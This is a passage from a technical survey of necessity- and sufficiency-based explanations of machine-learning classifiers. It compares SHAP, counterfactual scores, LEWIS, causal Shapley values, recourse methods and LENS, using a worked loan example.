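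*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the case for the conditional method. Suppose a lender removes a protected characteristic from its program but keeps a close proxy, as in redlining, where lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods. The marginal method assigns the protected characteristic no importance, whereas the conditional method can reveal the link. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends the marginal method for explaining a program and the conditional method for studying relationships in the data.

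Another weakness of conditional values is that they depend on which features the analyst lists. If we list only the job and savings in the loan example, the job's conditional value is 0.15. If the bank's table contains the savings column twice, the job's value falls to 0.10, although the program's decisions and the applicants are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same program could disagree for this reason. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional methods agree only when the features are independent.

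### Scores from altered inputs

Shapley values combine necessity and sufficiency in one number. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measure them separately. They start from Halpern's definitions of an actual cause, which a later section covers, and replace them with two scores that are easier to compute. Both use a search program that looks for counterfactual examples, meaning altered inputs that change the decision. If N is the number of cases and n is the number of examples requested for each, then

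- Necessity = (examples found by changing only this feature) / (n × N)
- Sufficiency = (examples found by changing any features) / (n × N) − (examples found with this feature fixed) / (n × N)

In the loan example with n = 1, savings have a necessity of 1. Their sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, because no change to the other entries alters the decision while savings stay fixed. The course has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0.

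An input is often necessary or sufficient for a decision, but not both. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a program with three yes-or-no inputs that answers yes if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. The first input is necessary for a yes, since the other two add up to only 0.2. But no input is sufficient on its own, since even the first contributes only 0.4.

They used the scores to check the rankings produced by SHAP and by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the program's outputs near the case in question. They tested 200 random cases from each of three datasets: Adult-Income, German-Credit and LendingClub. In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and it was often below 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a different decision. Sufficiency was near zero in German-Credit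 and Adult-Income, because the search could nearly always change the decision while a top feature stayed fixed.

Features that ranked higher generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education. In LendingClub, LIME ranked the loan grade, which the company assigns to predict repayment, first in 98 per cent of cases, and SHAP did so in 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual example, but its necessity fell quickly as the search had to find more examples.

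The poor results are partly due to the test. German-Credit has 20 features, so the test compares one feature with 17 that can all change at once, and the 17 have far more ways to alter a decision. The scores also depend on how well the search works. One of the two search programs, based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, had trouble finding several different examples for LendingClub with the top feature fixed. Since the formula counts every failure to find an example as evidence of sufficiency, the feature's sufficiency score went up.

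Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, measure necessity and sufficiency without the search. For necessity, they vary one feature of a case and count how often the decision changes. For sufficiency, they take a reference case, give its feature value to cases with the opposite decision, and count how many switch to the reference case's decision. This sufficiency score is closer to PS, which also starts from cases where the outcome is absent. They applied both scores to classifiers that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas, and found that LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked features differently from these scores.

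### Sets, masks and regions

A single pixel in a scan is rarely necessary or sufficient for a classifier's output, so some methods score groups of inputs. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, look for small sets of features that are sufficient, necessary or both. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the case x, and let f_K(x) be its average output when the analyst keeps the features in K and draws the others from a chosen distribution. The set K is sufficient if f_K(x) is close to f(x). It is necessary if keeping every feature except those in K gives an average output close to the average when no features are kept.

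They combine the two distances into one quantity to minimise:

α × (distance from sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (distance from necessity)

Setting α to 1 gives a purely sufficient explanation, setting it to 0 gives a purely necessary one, and values in between require some of each. If the combined distance is ε, the distance from sufficiency is at most ε/α and the distance from necessity is at most ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, neither distance can exceed 2ε.

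Bharti and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects bleeding in brain CT scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, because one bleed is enough for the diagnosis. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed, since any bleed left visible would keep the output high. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think the classifier had missed the other bleeds. In a comparison on 20 scans, several popular explanation methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones.

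Necessity in this sense differs from PN because it requires only that the output return to its average, not that the decision change. In one scan, masking all the bleeds brought the output down to about 0.64, the output for the average image. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program would still have reported a bleed.

In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply PNS to classifiers of time series, such as heart or brain recordings. Their explanation is a mask that marks parts of the recording as important. To test a mask, they replace either the unmarked parts or the marked ones with random values typical of the training data. PNS is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the unmarked parts are replaced and changes when the marked parts are replaced. PN is the probability that it changes when the marked parts are replaced, given that it stays the same when the unmarked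 parts are replaced.

One recording from an epilepsy dataset shows why necessity matters. Three methods each marked half of the recording, and each half was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the half chosen by an earlier method, TimeX, lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, so the rest of the recording must have supported the prediction just as well. The drop was 0.514 for the half chosen by its successor, TimeX++, and 0.740 for the half chosen by Ma and colleagues' method.

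They also used three artificial datasets in which the important parts are known. On a measure of how well a method ranks those parts above the others (1 is perfect), their method scored 0.746, 0.919 and 0.857, against 0.688, 0.896 and 0.832 for the best rival on each dataset. On a separate measure of how many of the important parts a method finds, at least one rival did better on every dataset.

Their method does more than query the classifier. Changing raw values in a recording can break the dependence of each moment on the one before, so they train a second model of the hidden factors behind the recording and how these affect one another over time. They then alter the hidden factors and let the changes spread. They still query the classifier, but they choose the altered inputs using a causal structure estimated from data.

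Chen and colleagues explain a classifier's general behaviour with a pair of regions. A is a region of possible inputs and B is a range of outputs, such as an approval score above 0.8. Their version of PNS is

PNS(A, B) = P(output in B | input from A) × P(output outside B | input from outside A)

Chen and colleagues search for a pair with a high score, describing A by an equation short enough to read. On four real datasets, their regions scored 0.988 for poisonous mushrooms, 0.982 for late loan payments, 0.950 for phishing websites and 0.750 for German credit. The best of 17 other methods scored 0.966, 0.881, 0.893 and 0.720. Six of those methods choose features rather than regions, so Chen and colleagues had to convert their results into boxes, which may have put these methods at a disadvantage.

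In the loan example, the definition gives a positive PNS to the course, T, even though the program never reads it. Let A be the files with T=1 and let B be approval. The approval rate is 0.68 among files with T=1 and the rejection rate is 0.68 among the others, so PNS is 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. This happens because files with T=1 more often have high savings. The formula that Chen and colleagues use in training avoids the problem by taking the features that define the region from one case and the remaining features from another. Their formula gives 0 for the course, and both formulas give 1 for high savings.

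### Inputs that never occur

Changing only one input can produce a case that could not exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a record for someone under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a program with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two, so changing any one alone almost always breaks the rule. The program's training data contained no such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet this output affects the explanation of ordinary cases.

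Suppose that, unlike in the loan example, nobody without a job had high savings. One program approves everyone with high savings, and another approves everyone with high savings and a job. They make the same decision about every real applicant, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. But if an analyst changes the job entry in an approved applicant's file to 0, the first program still approves her and the second rejects her. The job therefore has a necessity of 0 in the first program and 1 in the second.

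A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved differently on these inputs, so the resulting explanations made the classifiers look fair. Kumar and colleagues conclude that intervening on some features of a case is inherently misleading. They see the choice between marginal and conditional methods as a catch-22, since conditional methods avoid impossible cases but require a model of how the features are related.

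One reply is that the two loan programs do differ. If a clerk entered the job wrongly, one program would approve the applicant and the other would reject her, and querying shows which program the bank uses. This reply is good for an engineer checking the software. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the bank treats real applicants, because both programs treat them identically.

Rozenfeld replies that the marginal method is sound in theory and that its problems are practical, caused by sparse data or by programs that extrapolate badly. He expects that developers can often fix these problems at least partly. That may be true of accidental errors, but it doesn't help against a developer who designs the program to behave differently on artificial inputs.

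Analysts can also try to stay close to real cases. Bharti and colleagues did this with a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They used a generative model to redraw part of a face so that it matched the rest. The mouth alone was sufficient for the classifier to detect a smile, but it was not necessary. When they kept everything except the mouth, the generative model consistently drew a new smile, because the rest of the face still looked like a smiling person's. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes, and when they removed it, half of the new faces had no smile.

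The result for the mouth depends on the replacements as well as on the classifier. Mouths taken at random from other photographs would often not have been smiling. The loan example lets us calculate how much such a choice matters. Take an approved applicant with the course, a job and high savings, and replace only her savings entry:

| Replacement for the savings entry | Chance that the decision changes |
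|---|---|
| The opposite value | 100% |
| A value drawn from all applicants | 50% |
| A value drawn from applicants with the same course and job entries | 20% |

The program is the same in every row and depends only on savings. The last method produces combinations in the same proportions as real life, but it makes savings look the least necessary, because 80 per cent of people with a steady job have high savings and so most replacements leave the entry unchanged. The course scores 0 in every row. So the choice of replacements can greatly change the score of an input that the program uses, but an input that the program ignores always scores 0 as long as the analyst changes only one entry.

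Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect on three medical datasets in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*. They changed the sample of nearby cases that each explanation method uses and checked how well the method's ranking of features agreed with the features' necessity and sufficiency. SHAP agreed best when the sample contained only cases with the opposite classification, and its correlation with sufficiency was about 30 per cent higher than with its standard sample. LIME agreed best with equal numbers from each class, which raised its correlation with sufficiency by 33 per cent. Pawar and colleagues assumed that each feature can change independently of the others, which they list as a limitation.

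## The view that explanations must follow causes among the features

People can rarely change one fact about their lives without affecting others, even though an analyst can change one entry in a file and leave the rest alone. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves anybody whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. The lender rejects an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. An analyst who treats the two features as independent would tell her to earn 0.5 more. But if people spend half of any extra income, she needs to earn 1 more, and if they spend all of it, no increase in income will be enough.

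A feature that the program never reads can also affect its decisions. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of a program that set online prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The program did not use income, but poorer people tended to live further from those stores, so the pricing worked against them. Querying the program would give income a necessity of 0. But if income affects where people live, it affects the price through location. Galhotra and colleagues call this indirect influence, and they built their LEWIS system partly to measure it.

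In the loan example, querying gives the course a score of 0 in both stories, but a score that follows causes among the features should be above 0 in story B.

### How LEWIS scores a feature

LEWIS needs a causal graph and a representative table of past cases with the program's decisions. It doesn't need the program's code or the equations behind the graph. For each feature it compares a value x with a less favourable value x'. If the values have no natural order, as with the purpose of a loan, LEWIS infers one from the program's output. Let o be approval, o' rejection and k a set of characteristics that a group of applicants share. LEWIS's three scores are PN, PS and PNS within that group:

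- Necessity: P(o'_{x'} | x, o, k)
- Sufficiency: P(o_x | x', o', k)
- Necessity and sufficiency: P(o_x, o'_{x'} | k)

The scores describe the whole population if k is empty and one kind of individual if k lists every other attribute. For one rejected applicant in a German credit dataset, the loan's purpose had a sufficiency of 28 per cent, meaning she would have had a 28 per cent chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture.

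Without the equations, the graph and the table generally give only bounds. For necessity and sufficiency, these are Tian and Pearl's bounds applied within the group. For the combined score, LEWIS uses the wider bounds that Tian and Pearl derive from an experiment alone. The user can skip the experiment if the graph shows how to work out its result from past records.

Adjustment is the usual way to do this. The analyst finds the common causes C of the feature and the decision, and compares people who have the same values of C. The graph has to show that C and k together account for all the confounding and include nothing that the feature affects. If monotonicity also holds, the scores are exact:

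- Necessity = [Σ_c P(o' | c, x', k) × P(c | x, k) − P(o' | x, k)] / P(o | x, k)
- Sufficiency = [Σ_c P(o | c, x, k) × P(c | x', k) − P(o | x', k)] / P(o' | x', k)

The sum in the necessity formula estimates how often people with x would have been rejected if they had x' instead. For each value of the common causes, it multiplies the rejection rate among people with x' by how often that value occurs among people with x. Subtracting the actual rejection rate of people with x leaves the share whose approval depended on x.

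In story A, the steady job is a common cause of the course and the decision, so C is the job. Among people who skipped the course, the bank rejects 20 per cent of those with a job and 80 per cent of those without one. Of the people who took the course, 80 per cent have a job. The sum is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is also the actual rejection rate of people who took the course. The course's necessity is therefore (0.32 − 0.32) / 0.68 = 0. In story B, there is no common cause to adjust for, so the necessity is 0.53 as before. The sufficiency scores are also 0 in story A and 0.53 in story B.

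An analyst with the wrong graph would swap these answers. Adjusting for job status in story B gives 0, because it compares people with the same job status, and the course works by changing it. Failing to adjust for job status in story A gives 0.53.

Sometimes the graph alone determines a score. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if no chain of arrows leads from a feature to the decision, all three of the feature's scores are 0. This applies to the course in story A, whereas the general bounds only place its necessity between 0 and 0.47.

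### From scores to advice

LEWIS also produces recourse, meaning advice on how to get a rejection reversed. The user lists the features that the applicant can act on and the cost of changing each one. LEWIS then looks for the cheapest set of changes whose sufficiency is at least a chosen threshold α. Under its assumptions, this condition is

P(o | new values, k) ≥ P(o | current values, k) + α × P(o' | current values, k)

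Galhotra and colleagues fit a regression to estimate the left-hand side, which lets standard optimisation software do the search.

Suppose the bank rejects an applicant who has not taken the course and has no job or savings, and that the course would be easiest for her to get and the savings hardest. If monotonicity holds, savings have a sufficiency of 1 and a job has a sufficiency of 0.75 in both stories. With a sufficiency threshold of 0.5, LEWIS would recommend the job in story A and the course in story B. In both stories, it would recommend the job at a threshold of 0.7 and the savings at 0.9.

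For recourse, k includes only features that the action can't affect. When LEWIS scores the course in story B, it therefore ignores whether the applicant already has a job. About 6 per cent of the rejected applicants who skipped the course have one. If the course never causes anyone to lose a job, it can't help these people, because it works only by leading to a job. LEWIS would still give them the average figure of 0.53.

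More personal advice requires the equations as well as the graph, and data can't determine the equations. Plečko and colleagues give two models that share a graph and match the results of every survey and experiment, yet the same action succeeds for a particular person in the first model and fails in the second. Assuming monotonicity would rule out the second model, but the data don't justify that assumption.

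Recourse also assumes, as Tian and Pearl pointed out, that a person's background factors stay the same until she acts. In Plečko and colleagues' main example, a student fails an exam without having gone to office hours, then goes to them before the resit. Her score depends on office hours, ability, stress and sleep. In one version, she scored 0, the pass mark is 1 and office hours add 1 point. A standard counterfactual keeps everything else as it was, so she would certainly pass. But her stress and sleep will be different on the day of the resit, and allowing for this lowers her chance of passing to one half. The sufficiency score in LEWIS is a standard counterfactual, so it describes what would have happened at the first application. Plečko and colleagues propose collecting data on the same people before and after they act on advice, which would show how much their circumstances tend to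 change.

### How well LEWIS did in tests

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets, covering German credit, American incomes, reoffending in a Florida county and drug use. Real records don't contain the true scores, so the researchers checked the results against intuition and earlier research. In the credit data, credit history and the state of the applicant's current account had near-perfect sufficiency but low necessity. The researchers found this plausible because several things count towards a good credit rating, so losing one seldom reverses an approval. In the Florida data, they scored prior crimes separately by race and found that additional prior crimes were more likely to worsen the risk rating of a Black defendant than that of a white defendant.

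Plausibility is a weak test of an explanation, as the LEWIS paper's comparison with SHAP shows. SHAP ranked age highly in the income data, which the paper attributes to the correlation of age with marriage and occupation. LEWIS also gave age a high score for one person in that dataset, which the paper attributes to the causal effect of age on the same two features. Someone who doubted the causal graph could explain both results by correlation.

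They therefore also generated 10,000 rows of artificial credit data from known equations, so they could calculate the true scores. LEWIS's scores were consistently close to these. Age and sex affected the output only through other features, such as savings and the state of the current account. SHAP scored both near zero, whereas LEWIS's scores reflected their indirect influence. Galhotra and colleagues count this against SHAP, but a score near zero is correct if the question is which inputs the program responds to.

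To test monotonicity, they changed the equations so that being older sometimes hurt an applicant's chances. They measured the violation as the share of people approved at the lower age who would be rejected at the higher one. The scores stayed within 5 per cent of their true values when this share was below 0.25, and the ranking of the features did not change.

That result may not carry over to other data. Suppose that in story B, a quarter of the people approved without the course would be rejected with it. They make up 0.25 × 0.32 = 8 per cent of applicants, which raises PNS from 0.36 to 0.44 and PN from 0.53 to 0.65. The formula would still give 0.53, an error of 12 percentage points. Without confounding, the error in PN is the size of the violation (here 0.25) multiplied by P(o | x') / P(o | x), so it is larger when more people are approved without the cause.

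The recourse test used 1,000 rejected cases drawn from the artificial data and a threshold of 0.9. In every case, LEWIS found an action that passed the threshold at the lowest possible cost. On a larger problem, with 100 features to act on, the search took about 8 seconds.

In all the artificial tests, LEWIS used the graph that generated the data. The tests show that its formulas and search work when the graph is right, but they don't measure how inaccurate the scores become when an arrow is missing or reversed, or when a common cause is missing from the table. These are the errors a real user is most likely to make.

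### Shapley values that follow the arrows

Causal knowledge can also go into Shapley values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change how the calculation fills in the features that are still hidden. When the analyst reveals a set of features K, the expected output becomes

v(K) = E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)]

where the intervention acts on the person and not on the file. Revealing a feature therefore changes the features it causes but leaves its own causes alone. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a person's features and the program's inputs, because they want to explain the prediction in terms of the world.

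For the approved applicant with the course, a job and high savings, the values are:

| Feature | Marginal, both stories | Conditional, both stories | Causal, story A | Causal, story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Job | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Savings | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Only the causal values differ between the stories. In story B they equal the conditional values, because every arrow among the features follows the order course, job, savings and there is no confounding. In story A, the course has a causal value of zero and the job has a higher one than in story B.

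The course's 0.06 in story B is small because the calculation averages over all orders of revealing the features, including those that reveal the job or savings first. An asymmetric version always reveals causes before their effects, and it gives the course 0.18, the full amount by which taking the course raises the chance of approval above the average. Heskes and colleagues think which version is better depends on the context, but they warn that the asymmetric one is fragile. In their example, a program outputs yes when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is 1, and each input gets 0.25 when the output is yes. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one input to the other, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 0.5, even though the world and the program are the same as before.

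Heskes and colleagues give a real example, a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington. On one day in October and another in December, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal values were almost the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal values also gave credit to the season, which reflects that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The analyst had to supply only a rough order (the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather) and say whether features in the same group share a hidden cause or affect each other. Heskes and colleagues argue that the causal explanation is closer to how people think, but they did not test it on users and say that such studies are still needed.

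### What the applicant has to leave alone

Advice based on the right graph can mislead an applicant who doesn't know its assumptions. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adapts the salary example of Karimi and colleagues, in which the bank adds an applicant's income to five times her savings and the threshold for a loan is $225,000. An applicant earns $50,000, saves 30 per cent of it and started with a deposit of $25,000, so she has savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000. Suppose the bank tells her that her income and deposit are enough for the loan. She may conclude that she doesn't need her savings and spend $20,000 of them. The bank would then reject her, because her total would have fallen to $150,000.

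Beckers calls her income and deposit weakly sufficient, because they guarantee the loan only if nobody interferes with the other features. Savings of $45,001 are directly sufficient, since five times that amount passes the threshold whatever happens to her income. Limiting explanations to direct sufficiency would avoid the misunderstanding but also exclude a lot of useful advice. He therefore proposes strong sufficiency, in which the explanation also lists the features the person has to leave alone. The bank would tell her that her income and deposit are enough as long as she lets her savings build up as usual.

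Beckers points out that the sufficiency score in LEWIS is a probabilistic version of weak sufficiency. In story B, a recommendation to take the course has the same gap, because it relies on the applicant saving some of her wages once she has a job. She can't tell this from the score of 0.53.

He also proves that weak, direct and strong sufficiency are the same if no feature affects another. Methods that treat features as independent therefore can't express the warning. His definitions require perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which is much more than LEWIS requires. He offers them as an analysis of what a good explanation should contain, not as a practical method.

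### Explaining image classifiers through concepts

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, draw their causal graph over concepts that people recognise, such as grey hair or glasses, rather than over individual pixels, which would make a graph of little use. To test whether makeup would change a classifier's decision about a photograph, they intervene on makeup in the causal model and calculate how the other concepts would change. An image generator then redraws the face to match, and the classifier classifies the new picture. The probability that its decision changes is the probability of sufficiency.

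They tried this on a collection of celebrity photographs with two classifiers, one for whether a person looks young and one for whether they look attractive. For young women without makeup who were classified as unattractive, adding makeup had a sufficiency of 0.410 under the causal model and 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent. In the causal model, makeup can affect how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows look, and the attractiveness classifier responds to the nose in particular. The causal model mattered less for the age classifier. Making a young person old changed its decision with probability 0.972 under the causal model and 0.966 under independence.

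Bjøru and colleagues also calculated the range of scores over all equations that fit their graph and the data. For makeup it ran from 0.401 to 0.442, so the choice of equations made little difference. But this calculation assumes that the graph is correct, and they built the graph partly by asking a language model which way the arrows should point. It has an arrow from gender to smiling, which they concede may reflect how the photographs were selected. The image generator also produced poor pictures of grey hair, which may have affected the classifier's decisions.

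### When the user has no graph

Most people who want an explanation don't have a causal graph, but much of the research assumes one is available. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), for example, assumes a known structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

If the user has no graph, LEWIS assumes no confounding and monotonicity. For the whole population, it then gives the course a score of 0.53 in both stories, which is right in story B and wrong in story A. For an individual, LEWIS compares people who differ only in whether they took the course. These people have the same savings and so get the same decision, which makes the score 0 in both stories. That is right in story A. In story B, if neither the course nor a job ever does harm, the true necessity for an approved applicant with the course, a job and savings is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.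 Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that without a graph, their scores measure correlation and have a causal meaning only if the assumptions hold.

They reply that every explanation method relies on causal assumptions, stated or not. Many methods, for instance, treat the features as independent or rely on the assumption that altering the data imitates a real intervention. They also argue that an imperfect causal graph can still be useful, that users can check it against data and background knowledge, and that at worst LEWIS requires no more assumptions than its rivals.

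The reply works against anybody who uses a score from querying as advice. Someone who tells an applicant to change one input and expect a different decision is assuming that her other features will stay the same. A graph at least makes such assumptions explicit, so that a loan officer or the applicant can dispute them. The reply doesn't work against somebody who only wants to know how the program behaves, because that person needs to know only that the inputs cause the output.

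The claim that LEWIS is no worse than its rivals is also too strong. In story A, querying correctly gives the course a score of 0, while LEWIS without a graph gives it 0.53 across the population. A slightly wrong graph is not always good enough either, since reversing the single arrow between the course and the job changes the score from 0 to 0.53. Checking the graph against past records would not reveal this error, because both directions fit the records equally well.

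One alternative is to look for advice that works under every plausible graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both. In the loan example, getting a job helps in stories A and B, while the course helps only in B. But the same table fits a third story, in which savings help people get a job and the job leads to the course. Only raising her savings directly would help the applicant in all three.

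Li and colleagues fit equations to each candidate causal graph and search for the easiest action that leads to a favourable decision under every graph. In a partly simulated loan problem with four candidate graphs, they found such an action for 94 per cent of applicants when applicants could change their savings directly, but for only 20 per cent when they could not. With four more graphs, the latter figure fell to 2 per cent.

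Requiring an action to work under most of the candidate graphs, instead of all of them, gives more people advice but makes the advice less reliable. Li and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs. When the action had to work under every graph, 341 of 1,000 people got advice, and it would have worked for 251 of them. When the action could fail under up to four graphs, 436 people got advice, but it would have worked for only 184, because the true graph could be one of the four. Even the strict rule protects people only if the true graph is among the candidates, and a hidden common cause can exclude it.

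## The view that necessity and sufficiency need not be causal

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, David Watson, Limor Gultchin, Ankur Taly and Luciano Floridi hold that an explanation need not name causes, whether in the program or in the world. They accept logical, probabilistic and causal readings of "necessary" and "sufficient" as legitimate, and think the right one depends on what the user wants to know.

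Their definitions need a classifier f, a collection of cases z and a factor c. A factor is any yes-or-no property of a case, such as having taken the training course, and c(z) = 1 means that the case has it. For an outcome y,

- Sufficiency = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1)
- Necessity = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y)

Sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome, which people who test classifiers call precision. Necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor, which they call recall. If we predicted that everyone who took the course would get the loan, precision would be the share of our predictions that came true, and recall would be the share of approvals that we predicted.

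### Two ways to say "necessary"

In logic, there are two ways to say that a degree is necessary for a loan. "Everyone with a loan has a degree" is the converse of "everyone with a degree gets a loan", and "nobody without a degree gets a loan" is its inverse. The two are equivalent because swapping the halves of a conditional and negating both never changes whether it is true. This rule doesn't hold for conditional probabilities, so P(degree | approved) and P(rejected | no degree) can differ widely.

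Watson and colleagues give an example with 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a bachelor's degree:

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 |

The converse gives a necessity of 5/15, or one third, and the inverse gives 40/50, or four fifths. They prefer the converse, because two thirds of the successful applicants had no degree. In their view, the four fifths shows that lacking a degree is often sufficient for rejection, not that having one is necessary for approval. The two figures are equal if there are as many approved cases with the factor as rejected cases without it.

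They make the same criticism of Pearl's PN. On their account, removing the cause and checking whether the outcome disappears measures how sufficient the cause's absence is for the other outcome. Pearl's PS measures how sufficient the cause's presence is for the original outcome, so Pearl has two kinds of sufficiency and no counterpart to their necessity. They can still reproduce his figures by using a specially constructed collection of cases. The first half must be cases that had both the cause and the outcome, with the cause now removed. The second half must be cases that had neither, with the cause now added. Each case carries a tag for its half, and the sufficiency of the tag gives PN for the first half and PS for the second. Constructing this collection requires a causal model when the cases are people.

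The degree example is weaker evidence against PN than it looks. The four-fifths figure is P(rejected | no degree), whereas PN concerns approved people who have a degree. Watson and colleagues say their argument would hold even if the table came from a randomised trial. But Tian and Pearl's bounds would then allow any PN from 0 to 1, because the approval rate is 10 per cent with a degree and 20 per cent without.

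Their own measure also depends on how common the factor is. Suppose the trial gave degrees to 90 of the 100 people and the approval rates stayed the same. Nine people with degrees and two without would get loans, so the necessity of a degree would rise from 0.33 to 0.82, even though a degree would have the same effect as before. This dependence is reasonable in a description of who gets loans, but not in a measure of what a degree does.

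### How LENS searches for factors

Watson and colleagues built a program called LENS to find sufficient factors. The user supplies the classifier, a context, a list of factors and an order of preference among the factors.

The context is a distribution of cases, usually made by mixing the applicant's file with reference files, such as those of people who got the opposite decision. Copying some of her values into the reference files shows which values are enough to produce her decision, and copying reference values into her file shows which changes are enough to change it. The order of preference can reflect her circumstances. In one example, an applicant has just started a new job and would rather save more than leave work to go to college.

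LENS then works as follows:

1. It draws a sample from the context and sorts the factors from most to least preferred.
2. It takes each factor in turn, skipping any for which it has already accepted a preferable one, and estimates the factor's sufficiency.
3. It accepts the factor if its sufficiency reaches a threshold τ.
4. It reports the accepted factors and their joint necessity, which is the share of cases with the outcome that have at least one of them.

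Suppose we run LENS on the bank's records of past applicants and prefer factors with fewer conditions. At a threshold of 0.9, it accepts only high savings, which has a joint necessity of 1. If the records left out savings, a threshold of 0.75 would give only the steady job, which covers 80 per cent of approvals. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would add the course and raise the coverage to 84 per cent. A lower threshold therefore covers more of the routes to approval but includes less reliable factors.

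Watson and colleagues prove two theorems about LENS. The first is that LENS returns all the minimal factors and no others if the exact sufficiency of every factor is known. A factor is minimal if it reaches the threshold and no preferable factor does. The second is that, when sufficiency is estimated from a sample, no method with the same rate of false positives finds more minimal factors than LENS. Both theorems require a finite list of factors and a preference order that is transitive and complete, meaning that the user can compare any two factors. The orders in their experiments aren't complete. For example, a job and high savings can't be compared, because neither set contains the other. This does little harm, because the search relies only on transitivity.

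The theorems don't guarantee that the context suits the user's question, and Watson and colleagues warn that errors in the context can spoil the explanation. LENS may also have to check every combination of features. Nine features have 511 combinations and 20 have over a million, so LENS can't work directly on the pixels of an image. Watson and colleagues reply that the user's preferences can rule out many combinations and that people can't use long explanations. For emails, they grouped the words into a few parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. Replacing the sender and the first sentence was enough to make the classifier accept some spam as ordinary mail.

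### Tests against Anchors, SHAP and DiCE

Anchors is an earlier method that also looks for sufficient conditions but does not measure necessity. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presents a first version, defines an anchor as a set of constraints on the input, such as "education no higher than high school". The anchor's precision is the share of inputs meeting the constraints that get the same prediction as the original case. This is the same quantity as sufficiency in LENS, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also equates its own measure of sufficiency with it. The first version looked for the shortest anchor with high precision. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method now looks for the anchor that applies to the most inputs, among those that reach the precision threshold with probability at least 1 − δ.

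Watson and colleagues ran Anchors and LENS on 100 cases from the German credit data with a threshold of 0.9. Anchors missed the threshold in 14 per cent of cases and LENS in none. But Anchors is guaranteed to reach the threshold only with probability 1 − δ, and δ is 0.1 by default. If its failure rate were exactly 10 per cent, it would fail in 14 or more of 100 cases about one time in eight. In an appendix, Watson and colleagues concede that a lower δ might produce results as good as theirs, though they expect most people to keep the default.

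They also compared LENS and Anchors on short film reviews. A classifier correctly labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors' explanation included six of the seven words, whereas LENS found that "choose" alone or "even" alone was enough for a negative result. The LENS results depend on the word used to replace the others. For another review, the classifier labelled the usual placeholder for unknown words as positive, so the researchers used "plate" instead.

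In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the set of programs that fit both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that fits the prediction alone. They prove that anchors are not informative about decision trees, which are programs that decide through a series of questions, unless the trees are known to be shallow. Better searching can't fix this problem. A single factor from LENS is the same kind of statement as an anchor, so it should have the same weakness. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose how simple the program is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around a case.

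Watson and colleagues compared SHAP's highest-ranked features, in sets of one to nine, with the best LENS set of the same size, using 50 credit cases and 25 emails. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size, as expected, since LENS chooses its sets for their sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. Still, the result shows that a user shouldn't assume SHAP's top features are enough to produce the decision.

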